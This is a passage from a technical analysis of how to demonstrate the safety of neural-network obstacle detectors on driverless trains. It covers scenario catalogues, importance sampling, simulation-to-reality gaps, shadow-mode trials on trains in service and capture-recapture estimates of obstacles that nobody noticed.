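The railway needs to know the exposure weights to get that mix right. If it divides the tests by estimated weights, the limit rises by the largest factor by which any weight is underestimated. For example, if a scenario makes up 1% of encounters but the railway estimates 0.1%, the limit rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴. The weights of rare scenarios are the hardest to estimate. The example fleet, with 500 encounters a year, would meet a scenario with a weight of 0.1% once every two years on average. It would need about 20 years to see ten cases, and the weight would still be uncertain by a factor of about two in either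 direction.

The formula also holds only if the tests within a scenario are a random sample of that scenario. "A person on the track in rain at dusk" includes people in any clothing and posture, against any background, so 299 runs with one dummy do not establish the 1% limit even for that scenario.

### Scenarios missing from the catalogue

The formula needs one more term for encounters that fit no scenario in the catalogue. If these make up a share u of all encounters, and the detector misses a share pᵤ of them, they add u × pᵤ to the overall miss probability. Testers cannot measure pᵤ directly because they cannot stage scenarios they have not thought of, so a cautious analyst sets it to 1.

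The share u can be estimated from recorded encounters. Suppose a railway records 500 encounters and sorts them into 60 kinds, 15 of which have occurred only once. Any one of those 15 encounters would have been of a new kind if it had happened last. This suggests that the next encounter has about a 15 in 500, or 3%, chance of being of a new kind. This is called the Good–Turing estimate. Even if the detector missed only one in ten encounters of new kinds, they would add 0.3 percentage points to its miss probability, three times the limit for a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour at the example encounter rate.

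As the catalogue grows, new kinds of scenario become rarer. If the railway fixes the catalogue and the next n encounters all fit it, the zero-failure calculation gives an upper limit of about 3/n at 95% confidence on u, the share of encounters that are unlisted. The example fleet could show in six years that this share is below 0.1%. If the detector misses every unlisted scenario, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires the share to be below 10⁻⁵. Showing that would take 600 years, the same time as testing the detector itself.

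One advantage of this evidence over failure-free operation is that the railway can keep adding to the count when it retrains the network, because the catalogue describes the line rather than the detector. The railway can also collect encounters on trains with drivers, and several railways could pool their records if their lines were similar enough. But the count misses any encounter that nobody records, and the catalogue can go out of date.

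The value of u also depends on how finely the railway divides the scenarios. If the catalogue includes an entry for "any other object", every encounter fits and u is zero, but that entry then contains all the unfamiliar obstacles and has an unknown miss probability. If the catalogue distinguished every colour of coat, the railway would meet new scenarios almost daily. Changing the categories can move the uncertainty to a different part of the formula but does not remove it.

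A monitor that recognises unfamiliar input and stops the train could make unlisted scenarios less dangerous. Sahu and Carlan tried one with a network that recognises stop signs. The network missed 3.3% of the signs in the original images and 32.6% after they added artificial snow. The network missed 7.9% of the signs in the snowy images that the monitor accepted, which is a large improvement but still more than twice the original rate. Zeller and Schnitzer consider such a monitor, if reliable, necessary for dealing with corner cases.

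### The coupon-collector test

Human categories may not match the distinctions that a network makes. A tester may regard a person, a car and a tree as three different cases, while the network processes two of them in almost the same way and divides the other into many. Peleska and colleagues therefore doubt that testers can justify a sample of images without looking inside the network. The method that Gleirscher and colleagues proposed earlier builds the catalogue from the network itself:

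1. The testers treat each layer of the trained network as a smooth mathematical function. Two images belong to the same equivalence class if one can change gradually into the other without any change in the network's output along the way.
2. They draw obstacle images at random from a database until every known class has appeared. This is the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector has to buy to get every card in a set.
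3. They repeat this many times and record how many draws each run takes. From these records they choose a number of draws that is nearly always enough.
4. They suppose that another class exists, consisting of obstacles that the network misses, and assume a share of the database for it. They then calculate how many more runs they would need to draw it at least once with high confidence, and carry them out. If no such class appears, they conclude that the original set was complete.

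Strictly, the last step only rules out a missing class that is at least as common as the testers assumed.

Peleska and colleagues work through a later version of the test with invented figures. They assume ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, which gives 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of missed obstacles and three of false alarms, so there are 330 classes in all. Misses and false alarms each make up 2% of the images, so each class accounts for about 0.012%. Covering all the classes takes 52,617 draws on average. To be safe, they use batches of 90,000 images, for a total of 450,000 over five batches.

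In the example, the network misses an obstacle in 2% of all images, with an upper limit of about 2.1% at 99.9% confidence. Only half of the images show an obstacle, so the limit for those is about 4.2%. An ordinary random test with similar precision would need about 370,000 images. The method therefore doesn't save any images. Its benefit is that the sample covers every known class of error in the network.

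To look for a missing class, they simulate the draws with an extra class added. If it made up 10⁻⁴ of the images, every batch would contain it. At 10⁻⁵, one of the five batches misses it, so they conclude that a class missing from the test could be no more common than that. The 3/n rule gives a similar limit of 3/450,000, or about 7 × 10⁻⁶. They consider such a class negligible, which is reasonable for one channel that misses 4% of obstacles anyway, but not if all six channels of their detector missed the same class. At two encounters a day, the design allows joint misses in only 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ of encounters.

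The classes also cannot replace human labels marking the obstacles in the images. If the network misses a person in a picture, and the person is then gradually faded out, the output may stay "clear" throughout, so the picture with the person and the picture of the empty track could belong to the same class.

The main difficulty is whether the database represents the line. All the probabilities in the test are shares of the database, so a kind of obstacle that is absent from it cannot be drawn, however common it is on the track. If the database has no pictures of landslides, the testers could cover every class, find nothing new in 450,000 draws, and still know nothing about landslides. Peleska and colleagues used invented figures because no public collection of real railway obstacles existed when they wrote in 2023. Even when such collections become available, they expect developers will have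 to create many of the images by altering others. If the 450,000 images were variations on 1,000 real encounters, those encounters would support an upper limit of only about 3 × 10⁻³ on the share of missing kinds, rather than 7 × 10⁻⁶. Synthetic images add a further doubt, because Zeller and Schnitzer report that safe.trAIn could not show that it had closed the gap between synthetic and real data.

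### Coverage as a search for weaknesses

Scenario coverage is more convincing as a way to find faults than to measure their rate. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 takes this approach, sorting scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Developers should reduce the known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting its use, and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A scenario catalogue helps directly with the known scenarios and gives some structure to the search for unknown ones. However, Sahu and Carlan point out that the standard requires data sets to approximate the real world well but gives no practical guidance on collecting them.

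They suggest borrowing from defect-based testing, in which software engineers list the kinds of defect they expect and design tests to expose them. For a network, the testers choose a measure of data quality, such as pair coverage, and decide what kind of weakness it could reveal. If the test set falls short on that measure, they add images and check whether the network performs worse on them, which is a sign that the new images are useful. They then repeat the process with another measure. By this standard, the artificial snow was a good addition to the stop-sign images because it raised the miss rate almost tenfold.

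A search of this kind can find a weakness with far fewer tests than random testing. Suppose that a detector misses 10% of obstacles in a scenario that makes up one encounter in 1,000. If an engineer suspects a problem with that scenario and runs 30 tests of it, the chance of seeing at least one miss is 96%. Random testing would need about 30,000 encounters for a similar chance. Once the developers know about the weakness, they can retrain the network or exclude the scenario from the ODD, and either could make the railway safer even if no one has measured a hazard rate.

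Scenario testing is efficient because engineers choose difficult cases on purpose, so the results do not estimate the failure rate in service. A miss rate of 32.6% in snow would be far too pessimistic for a whole year. If snow made up 2% of encounters, the stratified formula would give an overall rate of 3.9%, but calculating that figure requires snow's share of encounters as well as the test result. Clean results are just as hard to convert into a failure rate. If the detector passes every test, the engineers have good reason to believe that it lacks the weaknesses they looked for. But how much that lowers the hazard rate depends on the weaknesses they did not think of, and the number of scenarios in the catalogue does not show how common those are.

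An assessor could reasonably require tests on both a catalogue of scenarios and a random sample of encounters. A scenario that occurs in one in 1,000 encounters has a 5% chance of being absent from a random sample of 3,000, and a catalogue would ensure that it is tested. The catalogue cannot replace the random sample, however, because only the sample includes obstacles in the proportions in which trains meet them.

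## Simulation and importance sampling of rare misses

A random sample of encounters shows how often a detector misses obstacles, but staging a large enough sample on real track can take decades. A simulator can produce encounters day and night without closing a line. Engineers can also use importance sampling, in which they simulate dangerous encounters far more often than trains would meet them and then weight the results to correct for the difference.

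### The cost of plain simulation

Plain Monte Carlo simulation draws encounters at random in the proportions that engineers expect on the line, runs the detector on each one, and counts the misses. If the miss probability is p, n runs produce np misses on average. This count varies by chance by about √(np), so the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np). Getting the error down to 10% takes 100 misses. At two encounters a day, a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows a miss probability close to 10⁻⁶ per encounter. Estimating a miss probability of 10⁻⁶ with 10% error takes 10⁸ simulated encounters.

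Whether this is practical depends on the simulator's speed. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes about 8 × 10⁸ runs of a simple road-junction simulator, which took three weeks and produced about 5,000 failures. More detailed simulators are much slower. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,000 plain runs of a commercial truck's driving software took 26 hours, or about 47 seconds per run. At that speed, 10⁸ runs would take about 150 years on one computer, or eight weeks on 1,000.

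Setting an upper limit on the miss probability takes fewer runs than estimating it. By the 3/p rule, 3 million runs without a miss show with 95% confidence that the probability is at most 10⁻⁶ per run, and 100 computers could finish them in 16 days. That is feasible for a railway, so computing time alone does not rule out plain simulation.

### The weights

Suppose heavy fog occurs in one encounter in 1,000. Engineers could simulate fog in half of the runs, which is 500 times its real rate, and count each miss in fog as 1/500 of a miss. Runs without fog would be about half as common as in reality, so each miss in them would count as about two.

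The same correction works for any description of an encounter. Let x stand for everything that describes it, such as the obstacle's size, the light and the weather. Let f(x) be the probability density of x on the line, and let m(x) be 1 if the detector misses the obstacle and 0 if it does not. The miss probability is

p = ∫ m(x) f(x) dx

Engineers now choose another density g(x) that favours dangerous encounters. Multiplying and dividing by g(x) leaves the integral unchanged:

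p = ∫ m(x) [f(x)/g(x)] g(x) dx

The right-hand side is the average of m(x) × f(x)/g(x) over encounters drawn from g. The simulator therefore draws n encounters from g, gives each one the weight w(x) = f(x)/g(x), and calculates

estimate of p = [w(x₁)m(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)m(xₙ)] / n

The estimate is right on average for any g that is above zero wherever misses can occur, but its variance depends on g. The ideal g would produce only misses, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal p, so a single run would give the exact answer, but engineers would already need to know p to calculate the weights.

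### An example with one cause of misses

Suppose that a single score describes how visible an obstacle is and follows a normal distribution. The detector misses every obstacle whose score is more than 4.75 standard deviations below the mean, which happens with a probability of about 10⁻⁶. The engineers move the centre of the sampling distribution to exactly that point and leave its width unchanged. About half of the runs now end in a miss. If z is the number of standard deviations below the original mean, the weight is

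w(z) = e^(−4.75z + 4.75²/2)

A miss at the limit has a weight of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and misses beyond it have smaller weights. With detections counted as zero, the average over all runs is 10⁻⁶.

The mean of the squared results is about 6.4p², and subtracting p² gives a variance of about 5.4p² per run. The relative error after n runs is therefore √(5.4/n), which falls to 10% at about 540 runs. Plain simulation would need about 180,000 times as many runs for the same precision.

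### An unsuspected second cause

Suppose the engineers do not know that the detector also misses obstacles in glare, whenever the score is more than 4.26 standard deviations above the mean. Glare adds 10⁻⁵ to the miss probability, bringing it to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The glare region begins nine standard deviations from the centre of the shifted distribution, so each run has only about a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of reaching it. After 540 runs, the engineers would still report about 10⁻⁶ with an error of 10%, although the true miss probability is 11 times higher. More runs would reduce the reported error but leave the estimate at about 10⁻⁶.

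The formula is still right on average, but this does not help anyone who runs the test only once. A run that reached the glare region would have a weight of about 5 × 10¹³ and raise the estimated probability to around 10¹¹.

Plain simulation would probably have revealed the glare problem, because 300,000 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one such miss. Importance sampling uses fewer runs by leaving out most encounters that look harmless, but an unsuspected cause of misses is likely to occur in the encounters it leaves out.

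*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result. If failures occur at both extremes of a normal distribution and engineers sample around only one, the estimate settles on the probability of that extreme alone, while the reported error stays small. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) includes a numerical example with two failure regions. A method that found only one of them gave estimates about 50% too low, usually with a reported error below 5%. An error of a factor of two would matter little for a hazard rate, but the error was this small only because the two regions were about equally likely.

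### Searching for dangerous conditions

Engineers rarely know in advance where a detector fails, so they use programs that search for dangerous conditions. The cross-entropy method starts from an event milder than a miss, such as a detection that leaves the train less than 200 m to spare. The program simulates encounters, keeps the worst ones, fits a new sampling distribution to them and repeats with a stricter limit until it produces actual misses. The result depends on the kind of distribution it fits. In the 2020 paper by Arief and colleagues, a single bell curve covered only one of the two failure regions, while a mixture of two bell curves gave a good estimate. But the engineers could choose two curves with confidence only because they already knew there were two regions.

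Subset simulation breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose that one encounter in ten leaves less than 300 m to spare, one in ten of those leaves less than 200 m, and so on for six steps. The probability that an encounter meets all six thresholds is 10⁻⁶, but the program only has to estimate probabilities of about 0.1. It creates the encounters for each step by making small random changes to those that met the previous threshold. In the same numerical case, a method of this kind gave an estimate that was 30% to 40% too low. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of industrial testing of automated driving, reports that practitioners already use similar techniques and regard scenarios with many variables as a key limitation. A camera image has far more variables than the speeds and distances of a few cars.

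Both methods also need some sign that an encounter came close to a miss. In fog, this could be the distance at which the detector reports an obstacle, which should shrink as the fog thickens. That distance would not help if the network never recognises a person in one unusual posture but detects everyone in similar postures at full range.

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train a program that disturbs the simulation, rewarding it for causing a failure with disturbances that are as likely as possible. Warner and colleagues used it to distort the position at which the truck perceived a car cutting in ahead. They also trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce a variety of dangerous distortions. Other programs learn to control the surrounding traffic, and in a railway simulator they could control trespassers and animals instead.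 *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) combines a learned search with importance weights from several sampling distributions, so that the estimate can include more than one kind of failure.

Engineers cannot easily check whether a search has found every kind of failure. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) proposes measuring how much of the true range of failures the search covers, but this requires a sample of the true failures. The 5,000 failures from the road-junction simulator were such a sample, and took three weeks of plain simulation to collect. Engineers can therefore measure coverage directly only where plain simulation can already produce enough failures without the search.

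### Guaranteed upper bounds

A partial remedy is to draw some of the encounters from the ordinary distribution. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share α of the runs from a distribution concentrated on suspected failures and the rest from the ordinary one. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), which allows them to derive an upper limit on the failure probability that holds for any finite number of runs. If N runs show no failure, their limit at 95% confidence becomes

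7 ln(40) / [3(N − 1)(1 − α)]

With α = 0.15, supporting a limit of 10⁻⁶ requires about 10 million failure-free runs, more than three times as many as plain simulation needs. If half of the 540 runs in the glare example came from the ordinary distribution, they could not support a limit below about 3%.

A sharper formula might reduce the 10 million runs, but not below the 3 million needed in plain simulation unless the engineers assume something about where failures occur. Extra runs in one region leave fewer for the others. Whatever distribution the engineers choose, some region with an ordinary probability of 10⁻⁶ will therefore receive no more runs than it would in plain simulation, and all the misses could lie in that region.

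The 2020 paper by Arief and colleagues assumes that any condition more extreme than one that causes a failure also causes a failure. If the detector succeeds at one distance and fog density, it must also succeed at every shorter distance in thinner fog. Each successful run therefore rules out failure in all milder conditions. A neural network learns the boundary of the region where failure is still possible, and the engineers adjust its threshold until the region includes every condition that has not been ruled out. Sampling around the most likely points in this region gives an upper limit on the failure probability. To find these points, the method also assumes that the conditions are normally distributed.

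The assumption is plausible for distance and fog. It is wrong for brightness, because a detector can fail in both darkness and glare, although engineers could treat the two separately. Clothing, posture and background have no obvious order from mild to extreme. Even where conditions do have such an order, a neural network's performance may not follow it, and a network might miss a person in light haze whom it would detect in thicker haze. The paper acknowledges that its guarantee does not cover such cases.

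### Reported speed-ups

The published results differ in what they accelerate. Some methods estimate a probability, and others only produce examples of failures.

| Source | Simulated system | Method | Accelerated result | Plain simulation | Gives a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arief and colleagues, 2020 | Car following another car, which takes 15 random actions | Upper limit from a learned failure region | 1,000 runs in about 400 seconds | 3.7 months | Yes |
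| Dietrich and colleagues | Drone holding its height | Guaranteed limit with α = 0.15 | Limit of 0.0138 after a million runs | Limit of 0.0143 after a million runs | Yes |
| Warner and colleagues | Commercial truck with a car cutting in | Adaptive stress testing | Collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs | No collisions in 2,000 runs | No |
| Warner and colleagues | The same truck | Diffusion model | Collisions in 3.1% of 300 runs | No collisions in 2,000 runs | No |

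In the car-following case, the method was about 24,000 times faster at checking whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸. However, a simple formula controlled the car behind, and the only random inputs were the accelerations of the car in front. The drone failed in about 1.4% of runs, so plain simulation already worked well and the method could add little.

The truck results are a poor guide to how often the truck would crash. When Warner and colleagues varied the settings of the stress-testing program, the share of runs that ended in a collision ranged from 3% to 100%, although the truck's software stayed the same. Stress testing also tended to find variations on a single pattern. The diffusion model found more varied collisions, from distortions that were much more likely to occur, but it found only nine collisions, and in four of these the truck could not physically have braked in time.

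Such searches can still help developers find and fix faults. Warner and colleagues grouped 300 of the stress-testing collisions by their patterns of position error and found three main types. They could also reproduce collisions from a group's typical pattern.

### Rendered images and error models

All the speed-ups so far apply only to failures in a simulator, and a detector may behave differently on the line. *PEM* (2023) compares three ways to include perception in a test. Engineers can drive a real vehicle, render artificial sensor signals, or replace the sensors and the detector with a statistical model of their errors.

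An error model runs quickly and shows how the rest of the train would react to a missed or misplaced obstacle. It can't be used to estimate the detector's miss probability, because engineers have to supply that as an input. The truck study used an error model whose position errors came from a specification, with a standard deviation along the road of 1 m plus 2% of the distance. Warner and colleagues argue that the results should hold for any sensor that meets the specification. But the model treats errors at successive moments as independent, and errors that persist from frame to frame could be more dangerous even if they were no larger.

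Testing the detector itself requires rendered images or lidar scans. According to *OSDaR-AR*, datasets from photorealistic railway simulators still differ too much from reality to replace real data completely. *SynRailObs* reports visible differences in shadows, lighting and scale between its artificial obstacles and real ones. It also had too few background pictures of darkness, rainstorms and overexposed scenes, because people seldom post such pictures online. Importance sampling would concentrate on these conditions, so the result would depend mostly on images that developers have had the least chance to compare with real ones.

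### Assumed frequencies

Even with perfect images, the estimate can be wrong, because the weights depend on f(x), the assumed distribution of obstacles and conditions. In the visibility example, if the standard deviation of scores on the line is 10% larger than the engineers assumed, the limit lies 4.32 standard deviations below the mean instead of 4.75, and the miss probability rises from 10⁻⁶ to 7.9 × 10⁻⁶. About 200 recorded scores would be enough to measure the standard deviation to within 10%, but checking that the distribution stays normal out to 4.75 standard deviations would take millions.

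Trains can record light and weather on every journey, so engineers can learn much about both without waiting for obstacles. It is much harder to find out how often a person in dark clothes stands in front of a dark hedge at dusk. Like a scenario catalogue, the simulator needs the frequencies of such combinations.

Fraunhofer's *Explainable Statistical Evaluation of an Automated Driving System Functionality* (2024) gives an example of this dependence. The safety consultancy exida simulated cars cutting in on a German motorway, with a risk target of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Car makers had not released their fleet data for publication, so exida used distributions based on experience. Over the full range of conditions, the automated car missed the target by a wide margin. When exida limited the most dangerous variables, the car met the target with a p-value below 10⁻³⁴. That p-value accounts only for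 random error within the simulation, not for errors in the assumed distributions. exida therefore proposes that the car monitor traffic and alert the driver when conditions leave the assumed range. A GoA 4 train has no driver to alert, but it could slow down.

### Measuring the gap between simulator and line

Suppose that engineers recreate each real encounter in the simulator. Let d be the probability that the detector misses the real obstacle but detects the simulated copy. If the simulator also draws its encounters in the right proportions, then

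real miss probability ≤ simulated miss probability + d

To support a real miss probability of about 10⁻⁶, the engineers have to show that d is at most 10⁻⁶. By the 3/p rule, this takes 3 million real encounters without such a disagreement. If the detector missed nothing in those encounters, the encounters would support the claim without any simulation. With 3,000 staged encounters, the engineers could only show that d is below 10⁻³. A simulated miss probability of 10⁻⁶ would then support a real miss probability of only about 10⁻³, which the staged encounters could have supported alone.

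A defender of simulation could object that this treats every disagreement as equally likely in all conditions. Engineers could instead compare the simulator with reality where misses are common. If the detector misses 10% of obstacles in dense fog, 300 staged encounters would produce about 30 misses, enough to check the simulated rate to within about a third. If the simulator also gave the right rates at other distances and fog densities, engineers could reasonably trust it in somewhat thinner fog, where misses are too rare to count. Such extrapolation is sensible for a physical effect that the simulator represents well, but the comparison in fog provides no evidence about glare, unusual clothing or objects that nobody has modelled.

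Comparing average performance is easier but far less sensitive. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) worked out a safety argument for the safe.trAIn project's driverless train. To address the difference between real and synthetic data, they ask that the network's average performance and the way it perceives a scene be sufficiently similar on both. Suppose a network finds about 90% of objects in 10,000 independent real images and in 10,000 synthetic ones. Chance alone could make the two results differ by 0.8 percentage points. If the network detected a certain group of people only in the simulator, and that group made up one encounter in 1,000, the average would change by only 0.1 points. The comparison would not reveal this failure, although it alone would raise the miss probability to 10⁻³.

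### Simulation in rail projects

safe.trAIn built a virtual test field to evaluate its perception software. As Zeller describes it, the system sets up computers for each test, installs the software, runs a scenario and displays the inputs and outputs for analysis. The project planned to test with both real and simulated data and to calculate the miss probability from scenarios in which the true positions of the obstacles are known. For its target of 1%, the engineers could limit d to 1% with about 300 real encounters without a disagreement, but a direct test of the target needs no more than that.

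AutomatedTrain, the German project behind the driverless depot runs, uses a chain of test environments. *A testing strategy to limit field tests* (Spenneberg, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers first test models of the system, then its software, and then the real computers with simulated sensor data. The project planned to use two commercial tools, dSPACE AURELION and NVIDIA Omniverse, for the sensor data. For situations that the sensor models cannot yet reproduce realistically, a locomotive can push a wagon carrying the sensors towards dummies on a closed 5 km track. Spenneberg and colleagues still consider tests with the final train on its intended line essential. They hope to have the test environments certified so that some of the final safety tests can move to the laboratory, and they regard producing suitable synthetic data as a central challenge.

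AutomatedTrain also uses ray tracing, which follows simulated laser beams from the train to an obstacle and back. For each possible position ahead of the train, the software calculates whether the lidars would return enough points from an obstacle of the minimum size. This is a good way to find blind spots before the lidars are installed. It shows whether an obstacle would appear in the data, but not whether a learned detector would recognise it.

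Neither project appears to have published a measurement of how often its detector gives different results for a real encounter and a simulated copy.

AutomatedTrain's data replay avoids the rendering problem because it feeds recorded sensor data back into the detector. A railway could stage 3,000 encounters once, record them, and run each retrained version on the recordings in a few days instead of spending another eight weeks on the track. People must first mark the obstacles in the recordings, and the sensors and their positions must stay the same. The developers also have to keep the recordings out of training. If they keep adjusting the network until it passes, the 3,000 encounters no longer count as an independent test, and the railway has to stage new ones.

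## Running the detector in shadow mode on trains in service

In shadow mode, a detector runs on a train with a driver but controls nothing, so it puts nobody at risk. If it misses a person on the track, the driver can still brake. The detector processes scenes with real people, animals and fallen trees in the proportions in which they occur on the railway, whereas recordings of staged encounters contain only the obstacles that the testers thought of. The method needs no closed line, dummies or artificial images, but somebody has to work out afterwards what was on the track.

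### From recordings to encounters

The safe.trAIn project field-tests new software in two stages, according to *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*. Engineers first collect data in shadow mode to validate the system under failure conditions. If that succeeds, they move to an "operative mode", in which the software also controls equipment such as the brakes.

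*Projekt AutomatedTrain* (Knitter, Höhne and Schultz, 2024) describes a data logger that stores all the sensor data, the detected objects and the system's decisions, and uploads them when the train returns to its sidings. To compare the detector with the driver, the railway also needs the train's speed and a record of when the driver braked or sounded the horn. Drivers' own reports are not enough. The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, describes a commercial system that monitors hundreds of locomotive signals for abnormal events, partly because drivers may not report near misses when stressed or tired.

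Reviewers then look at the cases where the detector and the driver disagreed. If the detector reported something and the driver did nothing, the report may have been a false alarm, or the driver may have overlooked the obstacle or judged it harmless. If the driver braked and the detector reported nothing, the detector may have missed an obstacle, or the driver may have been reacting to a signal. Late reports are easier to find, because an object too small to recognise at 800 m takes up much more of the image at 50 m, and reviewers can follow it backwards through the recording to see when it came into view.

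The railway has to define what counts as an encounter before the trial begins. *Automated Train Operations (ATO) Safety and Sensor Development* (Stoehr, Dvorak and colleagues, 2023) sets out requirements for sensors on American locomotives. It covers people and obstructions inside the foul volume, the space around the track that must stay clear for the train. Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026), a report on trains that park themselves, uses three zones called "Track", "Near Track" and "Protection", and a person in the protection zone makes the train slow down. Counting everyone in the outermost zone would produce many more encounters than counting only people on the track. A workable rule might count any object above a minimum size that was visible and in the foul volume while the train could still have stopped before reaching it.

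Marking every object in every frame would take far too long. *D7.4* (Neumaier, Köppel and colleagues, 2025) reports on recordings that the German and French railways made on operational trains between 2022 and 2024, from which eight scenes, with just over 200 frames in total, were fully labelled. The larger German dataset, which Digitale Schiene Deutschland presents as coming from real train journeys, covers only 88.2 minutes. One train running 5,000 hours a year produces about 3,400 times as much material. But to count encounters, reviewers need only note each obstacle's type and location, and how far away the train was when the obstacle came into view and when the detector reported it.

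### The yield of a fleet

At the example rate of one encounter per 10,000 train-hours, the example fleet has 500 encounters a year. The table applies the zero-failure bound, assuming that the railway learns of every encounter and the detector misses none.

| Miss probability to show | Encounters needed | 1,000 trains | 100 trains | One train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 7 months | 6 years | 600 years |
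| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 6 years | 60 years | 6,000 years |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 600 years | 6,000 years | 600,000 years |

A large fleet could therefore test safe.trAIn's 1% target within a year. It could also support a claim of a hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour in six years, but demonstrating 10⁻⁹ would be as impractical as in ordinary operation.

Equipping 1,000 trains would be a large project in itself. Spenneberg and colleagues point out that most changes to a rail vehicle, including new sensors, require a fresh safety assessment and approval before the vehicle can return to service. They consider data collection much harder on railways than on roads.

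Shadow mode yields less relevant data when the operational design domain is narrow. The AutomatedTrain project plans for runs between the sidings and the first station, on routes without level crossings. Knitter and colleagues assume that only authorised staff in high-visibility vests may enter the sidings. If each train in the example fleet spent half an hour a day on such runs, the fleet would collect about 180,000 relevant hours and 18 encounters a year, and would need 16 years to reach the 1% target. Encounters with staff may be more frequent in a yard, but the thousands of hours on the main line would mostly be evidence about a different task.

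### Obstacles that nobody noticed

The yield calculation fails if some encounters are never counted. Suppose a person in dark clothes crosses the track at night, and the driver does not see them and the detector misses them. The driver does not brake, the detector reports nothing, and the log looks the same as for an empty track. Only a collision would leave a trace, and then only if someone noticed the impact or found the damage. Spenneberg and colleagues make a similar point about replaying recordings. They say that without ground truth, an independent record of what was there, engineers cannot get a reliable pass or fail and can run only informal tests.

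Reviewers could watch the recordings in full, but at the example rate they would have to watch 10,000 hours for each encounter. Suppose they watched a random sample of 30,000 hours, about 17 years' work for one person, and found no unlisted encounter. They could then conclude only that unlisted encounters happen less than once in 10,000 hours, which is the assumed rate of all encounters.

Checking the detector's reports by hand removes false alarms, but it cannot reveal obstacles the detector missed. *Development of Railroad Trespassing Database Using Artificial Intelligence* describes an American study with this limit. An algorithm analysed more than 27,000 hours of live video from fixed cameras and detected over 29,000 trespassing events, and the researchers validated every detection manually.

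### Estimating the unseen by capture-recapture

The method biologists use to count fish in a lake can also estimate the number of obstacles, including those that both the detector and the driver missed. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second sample. The share of marked fish in the second sample indicates what share of the population they caught the first time. For obstacles, the two samples are those the detector found and those the driver saw.

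Suppose that the detector noticed 90 obstacles, the driver noticed 80, and 75 of these were the same. The detector found 75 of the driver's 80, or 94%. If it found the same share of all obstacles, its 90 make up 94% of the total, so the estimate is

90 × 80 / 75 = 96

The driver and the detector together noticed 95 different obstacles, and both missed an estimated one more. The detector therefore missed about 6 of 96, which gives an estimated miss probability of about 6%. It missed five of the driver's 80 obstacles, which gives the same figure, so the driver's list in effect serves as the test set. With only 80 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 14%.

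Relying on the driver's list also slows the test. If drivers notice 80% of obstacles, the fleet needs 375 encounters to obtain 300 that a driver noticed, and showing that the detector misses at most 1% takes nine months instead of seven. Reviewers also have to match the obstacles accurately. If they failed to recognise five of the 75 pairs as the same obstacle, the estimated total would rise from 96 to 103.

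The calculation assumes that the detector is as likely to find an obstacle that the driver missed as one that the driver noticed. This is doubtful because darkness, fog and distance make obstacles harder for both to see. Suppose that 20 more people in dark clothes were on the track at night and neither the driver nor the detector noticed them. The counts would still be 90, 80 and 75 and the estimate 96, but the true total would be 116. The detector would have missed 26 obstacles, or 22%.

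Analysts can correct for shared difficulties that they know about. Suppose the driver and the detector each notice 95% of 100 obstacles by day and 40% of 100 by night. If their misses are independent within each group, they notice 135 obstacles each and have about 106 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 172 instead of 200. Calculating day and night separately gives the correct total of 100 for each. But the night estimate can still be too low, because some people wear dark clothes and others carry a torch, and analysts cannot divide the data by every condition that matters.

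A lidar may reduce the bias because it works in the dark, where drivers see poorly. If it mostly found the obstacles that drivers missed, the estimate could be too high. A train following ten minutes later can provide another check for a fallen tree, though rarely for a person. Additional observers make the count more complete, but estimating how many obstacles they all miss still requires an assumption.

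The driver must also not see the detector's output during the trial, because once the system warns the driver, the two lists are no longer separate observations.

### Encounters cut short by the driver

In shadow mode, the driver's reactions change the encounters used to test the detector. A train at 60 km/h that brakes at 1 m/s², for example, needs 139 m to stop. Suppose the driver notices a person at 240 m and sounds the horn, and the person leaves the track while the train is still 180 m away. A detector with a range of 150 m could not have reported the person. Counting a miss would be unfair, because the detector might have reported them at 150 m, still in time, if they had stayed on the track. Leaving the encounter out removes a person the driver could easily see, so the remaining sample may be unusually difficult.

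If the person stays on the track and the driver starts braking at 240 m, the detector has more time than it would have on a driverless train. At ten frames a second, it gets about 12 frames between 150 m and 139 m, compared with seven at full speed. The train then stops about 100 m short of the person, and the detector can keep processing the same scene while the train stands there. A report made then does not show that the detector would have stopped the train. Reviewers therefore have to judge whether the first report came at a great enough distance to stop the train from its speed before braking, and even then the extra frames slightly favour the detector.

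### Repeated lines and missing seasons

Five hundred encounters a year may involve far fewer than 500 different obstacles. If five trains pass each obstacle on average before it disappears, the fleet meets only 100 different ones a year. Later approaches to the same shopping trolley add little evidence if the network responds the same way each time. Collecting 300 different obstacles would take three years at this rate, instead of seven months if every encounter involved a new one.

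Encounters can also concentrate in a few places. Railway Age's *FRA Issues Tech Reports, Research Results* reports that the American study recorded 21,202 trespassing events in a year at one level crossing in New Jersey, about 45 times the 476 at a trackside site in North Carolina. The cameras counted people whether or not a train was coming, so these are not encounter rates for trains. But they suggest that a trial could collect most of its encounters against the same few backgrounds, and a detector that works well there may do worse elsewhere.

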